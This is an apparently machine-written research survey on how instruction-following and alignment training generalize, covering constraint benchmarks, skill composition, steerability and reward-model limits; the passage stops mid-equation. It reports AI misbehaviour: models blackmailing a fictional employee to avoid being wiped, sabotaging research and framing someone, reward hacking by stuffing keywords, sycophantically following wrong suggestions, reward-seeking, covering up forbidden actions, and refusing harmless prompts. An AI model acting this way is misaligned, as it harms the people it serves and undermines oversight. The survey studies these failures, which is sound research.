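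Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on those 25 templates. They built IFBench, which has 58 new templates, such as including exactly N numbers or writing two statements for every question. The team attached one or two constraints to each of 300 requests that people had typed into a chatbot, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of early 2025, scored below 50%.

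The team concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval. The gap between the benchmarks doesn't prove this, because the team deliberately included challenging constraints in IFBench, and a model that had never trained on IFEval's templates might also do worse on them. One of the team's training experiments is stronger evidence. Many templates contain a number, as in "at most N sentences". A model trained with N between 20 and 40 and tested with N between 1 and 20 did consistently worse than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the one trained on the test range, and often better. So even a familiar constraint became harder when the number was unfamiliar, much as image models tuned on two to four objects had trouble drawing five or six.

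IFBench's new constraint templates are unseen primitives, so it doesn't test new combinations of familiar constraints. A model could fail it because it can't keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, even when that is the only constraint.

### Training on more constraints per prompt

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 templates for training, separate from the 58 in the test. They added constraints from these templates and from IFEval to ordinary requests, leaving out contradictory pairs, and trained models on the resulting prompts with GRPO. The reward adds up the constraints an answer satisfies, so a model gets partial credit for obeying two out of three.

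The team varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. Training with up to five or six worked better than training with up to three, although the test prompts never contain more than three. On IFBench, models did best when trained on more than one constraint at a time. Practice at combining constraints may explain this, but prompts with more constraints also give a model more practice at each one. A fairer comparison would keep the total number of constraints in the training set the same.

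Training on a wider variety of templates had a less uniform effect. The team kept all 29 new templates in the training set and added between five and 25 of IFEval's own. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score changed little. In another experiment, the team left out one category of constraint at a time. Removing the constraints on length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while removing those on capital letters or format barely changed it.

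The table compares several ways of training TÜLU 3, a public model with eight billion parameters. "General preference tuning" is the DPO stage that its developers had already applied.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT, then DPO on constraints | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO on constraints | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| General preference tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| General preference tuning, then DPO on constraints | 79.7 | 29.3 |
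| General preference tuning, then GRPO on constraints | 89.7 | 30.6 |
| General preference tuning, then the team's best GRPO recipe | 92.2 | 44.6 |

GRPO did better than DPO from either starting point with the same prompts. The best recipe gained 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench, a transfer ratio of 1.7. But IFEval had little room left for improvement, and as a share of the possible improvement, the gain was larger on IFEval (0.59) than on IFBench (0.26).

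The choice of prompts may explain why GRPO reached only 30.6 on IFBench in the comparison with DPO. DPO needs an example of a good answer, so the team kept only prompts for which at least one of five models had satisfied every constraint. Of the answers that did, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five, so both methods trained on few prompts with many constraints. GRPO doesn't need example answers, so it can also train on prompts that no model has answered perfectly.

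### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the task

A model can satisfy every constraint without answering the user's question. In one example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The answer also had to include certain keywords, use the word "interview" at least five times, run to at least 972 words and highlight six sections. A tuned model repeated the keywords in bold type and did no calculation. This is reward hacking, because a checker that tests only the constraints gives a high score to a useless answer.

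The best recipe also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3. To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model. An answer that satisfied at least some of the constraints earned an extra point if the reward model rated it highly, and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, leaving less than a quarter of the original gain. The team calls the loss in constraint-following slight, a description that fits IFEval better, where the score was still 86.1. This version trained for only 1,100 steps, so longer training might recover more of the gain.

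Part of the difficulty is doing the task and obeying the constraint at the same time. The team trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ordinary single requests. It scored 45.9 on IFBench when the task and constraint were given together, but 71.7 when the conversation already contained an answer and the model only had to rewrite it.

### VerIF and the meaning of "unseen"

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) report wider transfer in *VERIF*. They trained models with GRPO on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The constraints covered length, keywords, format, content and style. Programs checked the first three types, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judged content and style. Training the SFT version of TÜLU 3 this way raised the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint satisfied from 68.4% to 84.5%. Scores improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, including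 some absent from training, although the trained types improved more.

This result is compatible with the low scores on IFBench, because the two teams mean different things by "unseen". The constraint types missing from VerIF's training data still belong to IFEval, and developers had been creating training data for IFEval's constraints for some time. The starting model could already satisfy many of them. Its success rate was over 20% higher when Peng and colleagues gave it 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. Tuning could therefore improve the score by making the model more reliable at things it could already do. On IFBench's constraints about individual words, by contrast, TÜLU 3 started at 7%.

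Peng and colleagues report IFEval success for both single constraints and whole prompts, so their results also allow a rough check on whether the model got better at combining constraints.

| Starting model | Single constraints | Whole prompts | Whole prompts, predicted from single constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 3 SFT | 76.3% → 89.3% | 68.4% → 84.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.4% → 82.7% | 59.9% → 75.6% | 75.8% |

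Before tuning, TÜLU 3's whole-prompt rate matched the independence baseline for prompts with about 1.4 constraints (0.763^1.4 = 0.684). Applying the same exponent to the tuned model's per-constraint rate of 89.3% gives 85.3%, slightly above the actual whole-prompt rate. The baseline fits the other model just as closely. Better performance on single constraints therefore accounts for the whole gain, with no sign of a separate improvement at combining them. However, IFEval has few constraints per prompt, so it might miss an improvement that mattered only for longer lists.

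In another VerIF experiment, scoring only part of a request made the model worse at following constraints. About 78% of the constraints in the training data concerned style or content, but the team removed the judge and rewarded only what a program could check. This training lowered the model's score on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints, from 63 to 59. Training with the full reward raised it to 72.

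### Random sets of writing skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on new combinations of 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each skill has an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so any large language model has probably seen it in training. The test picks one topic and k skills at random, and the model must write a short text on the topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. GPT-4 or another model grades the result, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit.

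The argument against memorization is that even a huge training corpus can contain only some of the possible combinations of skills and topics. There are 166,650 ways to choose three skills out of 101, and about 79 million ways to choose five. With 100 topics, that makes nearly eight billion possible requests for five skills. The skills and topics are also fairly rare in ordinary text.

Some of a model's successes could still come from combinations in the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains at most 10% of all combinations and the model succeeds on 15% of all combinations. Even if it succeeds on every combination in the corpus, at least a third of its successes must be on new ones. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and most of those with six, used a combination of skills and topic that was absent from its training data.

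These estimates are for the finished GPT-4, so they don't show whether preference tuning helped it combine skills. Several models adapted from LLaMA-2 ranked well above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard but did worse on SKILL-MIX. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models' developers had trained them on material resembling the leaderboard's tests.

### Tuning on two skills and testing on more

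Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested a model on SKILL-MIX before and after fine-tuning. They used SFT to train LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on 13,957 texts that GPT-4 had written with one, two or three skills and that had earned full marks. The training texts with two or three skills included only literary and rhetorical skills. The main test covered the other 48 skills, such as logic and common-sense reasoning, along with new topics.

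The single-skill training texts covered all 101 skills, including the 48 that the team describes as held out. The model therefore practised each of those 48 alone but never with another skill, like the kite in the earlier grid. Combinations of these skills meet the definition of compositional novelty, although the topics were also new.

The table gives the percentage of texts with full marks. The baseline uses the single-skill success rate of the model trained on one to three skills.

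| Skills requested | Before training | Trained on 1 skill | Trained on 1–2 skills | Trained on 1–3 skills | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 87 | 95 | 96 | – |
| 2 | 28 | 43 | 75 | 78 | 92 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 37 | 88 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 85 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 82 |

Training on single skills nearly doubled success with one skill but left success with three almost unchanged. Adding texts that combined two skills raised the three-skill success rate from 5% to 25%, although no training text combined three. Improvement on single skills can't explain this increase, since the single-skill success rate rose only from 87% to 95%, which would raise the three-skill rate predicted from single skills alone from 66% to 86%. The model seems to have learned something about combining skills that also applies to skills it had not combined in training.

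Even so, the results remain far below the baseline. One reason may be the length limit, which forces at least one sentence to show two skills. The model also showed a smaller share of the requested skills as the list grew, from 88% with two skills to 60% with five. Image models show the same pattern on GenEval 2's longest prompts.

GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the test, so it might have favoured a model that imitated its style. Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus and reached the same conclusions. They also found that LLaMA-2 improved more when fine-tuned on 8,000 texts, including about 2,000 with three skills, than on about 10,000 texts with one or two. This agrees with the IFBench result that training on longer lists of constraints works better. But the experiment used SFT on good examples, so it can't show whether training with rewards would teach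 the same skill.

### Supervised and preference tuning on unfamiliar requests

An earlier study compared SFT and preference tuning directly, though without controlling the combinations. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, looked at three versions of LLaMA 7B:

- a model trained with SFT
- the same model with best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 answers
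- a model further tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model and a KL penalty

In the summarization experiments, the models learned to summarize Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary. Best-of-16 did best on both kinds of text, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on news by about the same amount, so RLHF was better than SFT overall but not more robust to the change.

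One test of instruction following used a new set called Sequential Instructions, in which each request has several steps that often build on one another. Performance fell much less with RLHF than with SFT on this set, but by about the same amount on an easier set of unfamiliar instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as requests move further from the training data.

The study comes closest to testing several instructions at once with Sequential Instructions. But it didn't control which steps or combinations had appeared in training, and GPT-4 compared whole answers instead of checking each step. The RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgments.

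RLHF produced better summaries but less variety. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Strengthening the KL penalty worsened performance and reduced variety further, which is surprising because the penalty helped preserve variety in Flow-GRPO.

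Later work complicates the contrast between SFT and RLHF. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a generalization bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features well. Bounds of this type normally concern new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so they don't explain success on Sequential Instructions or on new combinations.

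### New mixes of preferences

People also combine preferences about how a model should answer. A beginner might want brief explanations with several alternatives, while an expert might want one detailed answer. Developers can put such preferences in a system message, which contains standing instructions that come before the user's request.

In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on many mixes of preferences could follow new ones. They took about 66,000 requests and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each request and an answer to suit each message. Each message combined preferences about style, the reader's background knowledge, how informative the answer should be, and harmlessness. They then trained Janus from Mistral 7B using SFT on all 197,000 answers.

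The test had 921 new system messages. Human raters judged Janus's answer better, or both answers good, in 66% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 75% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct. The team also used DPO on a version of Janus trained on a third of the data. Its average score rose from 4.14 to 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most of what the model learned came from SFT.

A further comparison shows how much the system messages themselves contributed:

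| Training data | Score on new system messages |
|---|---|
| Generally helpful answers, no system message | 3.88 |
| Generally helpful answers, one standard message | 3.87 |
| Answers written for varied preferences, messages removed | 4.01 |
| Answers written for varied preferences, with their messages | 4.17 |

Training on answers to varied preferences helped even without the system messages, and including them added another 0.16 points. But Janus's score fell only slightly when the researchers left out the system message at test time, so much of the score must reflect general quality rather than how well the answers fit a particular mix of preferences.

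The test messages were new, but the researchers didn't hold out pairings of familiar preferences. The training data contain nearly 800,000 different preference descriptions, or about four for every message, so few can have appeared more than once. The preferences in a new message were therefore likely to be worded in new ways as well as newly combined. A stricter test would use a short fixed list of preferences, train the model on "brief" and "for a beginner" only in combination with other preferences, and then ask for a brief answer for a beginner.

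### When tuning makes an instruction stop working

Preference tuning can also make a model worse at a combination it handled before. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side in questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. They then gave the models a question with an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite side. They call the ability to follow such instructions steerability.

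A question counted as a success only if the model followed the instruction in both directions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions left out of training. "Recognition training" is extra SFT in which the model identifies which answer matches a described view.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side with no instruction | 50% | 100% | 90% |
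| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The loss of steerability extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1 also reduced steerability. With DPO, steerability stayed above 80% under a strong KL penalty but fell below 25% under a weak one.

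These results go further than the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found. A model that gives similar answers by default may still give a different one on request, but these models also lost much of their ability to do so. The training data always favoured the same side and never included an instruction to take a side, which helps to explain this loss, because the model could earn the best score without learning to use such an instruction. Janus, by contrast, was trained on requests that each came with three different messages and three different answers.

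The loss was much smaller when models answered in their own words. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side, scores for answers written under an instruction to oppose the training fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which still leans toward the requested side. Dierking and colleagues also note that developers usually train on many objectives at once, so deployed models may lose less than models trained on a single one-sided signal. But they cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models on a broad range of tasks.

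Recognition training restored steerability without any examples of the model being told to take a side, and it mostly preserved the trained preference. The recognition prompts were worded much like the steering prompts, which may have made transfer easier. After this training, seven of the 12 models gave less than 20% of their probability to the two answer letters, so their scores are based on two unlikely outputs. The five models that kept at least half of their probability on the letters still followed instructions in both directions on 95% of questions.

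## Trained values and caution in unfamiliar situations

Developers also tune language models to be honest, avoid causing harm and accept human oversight, but they can't train on every situation where this matters. Just 20 roles, 20 sets of tools, 20 goals and 20 kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a threat of replacement, make 160,000 possible combinations. Ignoring a word limit is usually just a nuisance, but an agent with access to a company's email could do serious harm the first time it encounters a combination that its training didn't cover.

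In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests that used fictional versions of such situations. In one, a model working as an email agent reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools. The model was trained to resist harmful requests in conversation and to use tools for other work, but it had little training in avoiding harmful behaviour while using tools.

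### Teaching the action or the reason

The team tried several ways to close the gap, mostly by giving Claude Sonnet 4 further SFT. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The obvious approach was to train on scenarios like those in the test, so the team generated some and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. For another version, they told the model to think carefully about ethics while it wrote the training answers, then removed that instruction before training. In these answers, the model discussed its values more openly. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

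| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice about other people's dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. A model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

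Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The two sets of test-like cases support this, since the model behaves well in both and they differ mainly in how much it discusses its values. The rewriting result is harder to interpret, because rewriting could improve the advice in other ways.

The team also ran an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after Anthropic trained it on test-like cases. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a difference the blackmail test alone would not have shown.

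### Documents, stories and unused tools

The team also tried changing what a model learns about AI before chat training. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, then on ordinary chat examples. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted the test scenarios. Adding about 12,000 stories that showed a character's thoughts and emotional balance cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the other documents alone. The team doesn't know whether the emotional balance mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

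The improvement also persisted through later training. The team ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, and those first trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage on the broader audit.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned to expect in pretraining. By this explanation, a model faced with Kyle's affair continues a dramatic story about an AI, and many such stories end badly. In a small experiment that fits this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in the sabotage scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The dilemma stayed the same, so at least some of the model's good conduct depended on the name.

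The team also broadened the reinforcement learning data by adding descriptions of tools that didn't help with the task and by using longer, more varied system prompts. The users' requests stayed the same. Behaviour in the fictional scenarios then improved slightly faster, and the difference was statistically significant. Because the team changed the tools and system prompts together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

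### A less optimistic view from the same company

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a bleaker assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is a general judgement in an account of the team's research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But the account also mentions real incidents, including AI systems that attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues made controlled comparisons, but of behaviour in fictional scenarios. They also monitored scores on those scenarios while trying many versions of their data. This lets the test influence the choice of method, so their broader audit is better evidence.

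The two accounts are compatible. A team that searches through many datasets can find a few that transfer well even if most don't, and Kutasov and colleagues' most direct method transferred poorly. The models have also changed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model like that behaves well in a test, its written reasoning may reveal less about why, and therefore less about whether it would behave well elsewhere.

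### Crossing traits with subjects

OpenAI built training data that resembles the grid of objects and colours. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues combined 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, with 12 subjects, such as health, law and engineering. In one example about truthfulness and health, a user can't find a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. The assistant should withdraw the claim and not invent a new source.

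The team trained one model on a mix of 5% this data and 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data, and another on ordinary data alone with the same amount of computing. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.607 and the second 0.406. The first model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and helpfulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

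A further experiment held out nearly the whole grid. The special 5% now covered only health, but the model still improved on 17 tests about other subjects, including tests of cheating on programming tasks and deception in written reasoning. Conversely, a model whose special data excluded health and science improved on tests of physical and mental health.

A trait learned in one subject can therefore affect behaviour in others. But the ordinary 95% of the data may have rewarded some of the same traits in those subjects, so the pairings may not have been entirely new. The improvement could also be a general shift in manner, as when a painterly style spread from animals to teapots in the image experiments. Developers want a general shift towards honesty, but a general shift towards caution will also make a model careful where it shouldn't be. Holding out a single pairing, such as truthfulness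 in engineering, would be a more precise test.

Outside researchers have reproduced part of the result. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with 100 steps of GRPO. The model improved on subjects left out of the trait training and on separate safety tests. Two newer models from other developers improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

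Training aimed at specific failures can transfer too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery, and tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. The best methods also helped on a benchmark left out of the search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This looks more encouraging than Kutasov and colleagues' result with test-like cases. Optimizing for several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed with a fix that worked on only one.

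### A model built to generalize badly

Training can also improve behaviour in one setting and ruin it in another, even when both require the same skill. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

The experiment used 375 multiple-choice science questions, each presented under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". SFT then taught Gemma 3 1B Instruct to play two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. Each answer starts with the character's name. After this stage, the model chose each character about half the time under either label.

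The team then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. They tested the model on held-out questions under both labels.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as Alice | about 50% | about 100% |
| Correct under label A | 40% | 63% |
| Correct under label B | 40% | 0% |

The model gained 23 points under one label and lost 40 under the other, a transfer ratio of −1.7. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B instead reversed the pattern.

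A short calculation shows why. Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed characters, where character i has probability wᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training questions. The average reward of the whole mixture is R = Σ wᵢrᵢ. If each wᵢ comes from an adjustable score through the usual softmax formula, gradient ascent changes that score at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

Suppose Alice and Bob each start at 50%, and Alice earns 0.6 under label A while Bob earns nothing. R is then 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The calculation doesn't use behaviour under label B. With enough training, every character that earns less than the best one disappears. If several tie for the best, those that were more common at the start grow faster.

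The result also held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. In a version with six labels, a model trained on three of them learned to refuse under the other three. In a version that used years, training on tasks marked 2025 made the model perform poorly on tasks marked 2026. Training it on 2026 tasks then did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks, so a developer who kept retraining on the latest tasks would still have a model that performed poorly on the next year's.

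These failures were deliberately trained in with SFT, so they are weak evidence of how often similar failures arise by accident. They do show that a higher training score, even on the same questions as the test, doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new context. Claude's behaviour depends on its own name, which suggests that ordinary models may also have something like separate characters, though far less clearly separated.

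### Harmless requests with alarming words

A label made Barzdukas and colleagues' models refuse harmless questions, and a single word can have the same effect on ordinary chatbots. XSTest, a set of prompts that Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, tests for this. It has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Another 200 prompts are similar but harmful.

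This is a test of new combinations if safety tuning has mostly paired alarming words with harmful aims:

| | Harmless aim | Harmful aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | tuning: answer | – |
| Alarming words | test: answer | tuning: refuse |

A model could respond correctly to every tuning example by reacting only to the wording, then refuse every harmless prompt in the test. To pass, it has to respond to the aim of the request, which tuning never required it to separate from the wording. The test also needs the contrasting harmful prompts, because a model that never refuses would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

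XSTest can't show that the combinations are new to a particular model. Its prompts have been public since 2023, and developers may have trained on them or on close imitations. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 machine-written prompts, so it is harder to prepare for individual ones, but it doesn't control what a model saw in tuning either. A cleaner test would tune a model on "kill" only in violent requests and on "process" only in computing questions, then test it on requests that combine the two words.

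Refusal training does not always carry over to harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. Developers therefore need to measure how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, both before and after tuning, because making the model generally more cautious can lower the first rate while raising the second.

### Why some traits spread

Reinforcement learning can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows a trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer,

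change in how common the trait is = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 40% of answers agree with the user, and a training step makes those answers 5% more likely on average. The share rises to 42%, a change of 0.02, whether or not agreement affected the reward.

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included somebody's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation closely tracked this change. The habit probably spread because following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, and the model earned the same reward for following a correct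 suggestion as for doing the arithmetic.

How common a trait is at the start matters too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 318 training runs in which its developers predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning. Starting frequency helped, but they predicted better when they combined it with the behaviour's advantage under the reward. Write p for the share of outputs that show a behaviour and g for its advantage in reward. The log-odds of the behaviour, ln(p / (1 − p)), then grow at a rate proportional to

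g · p · (1 − p)

When a behaviour's share p is 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and when p is 1%, it is about 0.01. A behaviour with a 1% share therefore starts growing about 25 times more slowly than one with a 50% share and the same advantage.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test claims about them. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many environments (kinds of training task, each with its grader). One strategy that works in all of them is to seek reward, which means working out what the grader scores highly and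 producing it.

### What wider training favours

The Beam formula gives a rough idea of why variety could have this effect. Suppose that in each environment 1% of outputs use a local trick that works only there, while 0.01% use reward-seeking, which works everywhere, and that both earn the same reward. Every training step reinforces reward-seeking, but a local trick is reinforced only by steps in its own environment.

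| Environments, same total training | Which strategy becomes common first |
|---|---|
| 10 | local tricks, about ten times sooner |
| About 100 | roughly a tie |
| 1,000 | reward-seeking, about ten times sooner |

If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would need about ten times as many environments to dominate. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, reports the same kind of trade-off, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at first. A comment on the post points out that this happens only if learning to seek reward in one environment makes the model more likely to do so in others, which the table assumes.

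The usual advice for improving generalization is to widen the training data, and much of the evidence so far supports it. Image models trained on more combinations of concepts did better on new ones, and Claude behaved better after training with tools it didn't need. The prediction is consistent with this evidence, because variety weakens habits tied to a single environment and strengthens whatever works across many environments, which could just as well be honesty or a real effort to do what the user wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that training can favour good motivations almost as strongly as any others, especially with techniques designed to help them.

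The graders partly determine which general strategy wins. Suppose honest work earns a full reward of 1 in 95% of environments, but in the other 5% a faulty grader gives it only half. Honest work then averages 0.975, while a strategy that always satisfies the grader averages 1. In Barzdukas and colleagues' calculation, any such gap is enough for the higher-scoring strategy to win in the long run. Adding environments with the same proportion of faulty graders wouldn't remove the gap, so developers who widen their training data need to check the new graders as carefully as the new tasks.

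If the graders are sound and the two strategies score equally, the one that is more common when reinforcement learning begins has the advantage. This is a reason to teach good conduct beforehand, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their documents and stories.

Evidence about reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning, taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Both experiments compared models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, whereas testing the prediction about variety requires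 comparing models trained for equally long on few environments and on many.

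## Whether the reward model itself judges new combinations correctly

An image model may still draw red dogs badly after preference tuning that never paired dogs with red. The cause may be a reward error, in which the reward model misjudged the pictures, or a model error, in which the reward model judged them correctly but the image model didn't learn to score well. More tuning could fix a model error, but it would make the effects of a reward error worse.

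| | Tuned model produces what scores well | Tuned model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is right about red dogs | Success | Model error |
| Reward is wrong about red dogs | Reward error, with high scores for bad pictures | Both errors, though some pictures may be right by luck |

To tell the causes apart, researchers can have people and the training reward model judge the same held-out pictures. Suppose the tuned model draws 100 pictures for the prompt "a red dog" and people accept 50. If the reward model rates 90 as good, it is wrong about at least 40. If it accepts exactly the 50 that people accept, the reward model is right and the other 50 pictures are the tuned model's errors.

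The test also needs some correct pictures from another source, such as a stronger image model. If the tuned model gets every red dog wrong, low scores for all its pictures don't show that the reward model would give a correct one a high score.

### What image reward models can tell apart

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* tests reward models without an image generator. Each test item has one image and two prompts, only one of which is correct, and the reward model passes if it gives the correct prompt a higher score. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Because both prompts are paired with the same image, the image's beauty can't determine which prompt scores higher. The last column gives accuracy on an ordinary test of which pictures people prefer.

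| Model | Same things, rearranged | Attributes swapped | Position | Number | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57% | 84% | 52% | 56% | 65% |
| PickScore | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% | 62% |
| HPSv2 | 54% | 67% | 50% | 56% | 66% |
| HPSv3 | 67% | 72% | 86% | 63% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83% | 96% | 97% | 71% | 57% |

The three older reward models do little better than guessing on position and number. Their scores give an image model almost no training signal for putting a cup on the correct side of an umbrella, which may explain why tuning on HPSv2 lowered scores for position and number in the Pref-GRPO experiments. The tests don't control for which combinations the reward models saw in training, but a reward model that can't judge position in general is unlikely to judge it correctly for a new pair of objects.

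HPSv3 started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the last two rows show the effect of preference training. The model became ten points better at predicting which picture people prefer and about 24 points worse at detecting swapped attributes.

The likely reason is the form of the data. A standard preference example has one prompt and two pictures, which may differ in style, flaws and correctness all at once. Write the reward for image x and prompt c as

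r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

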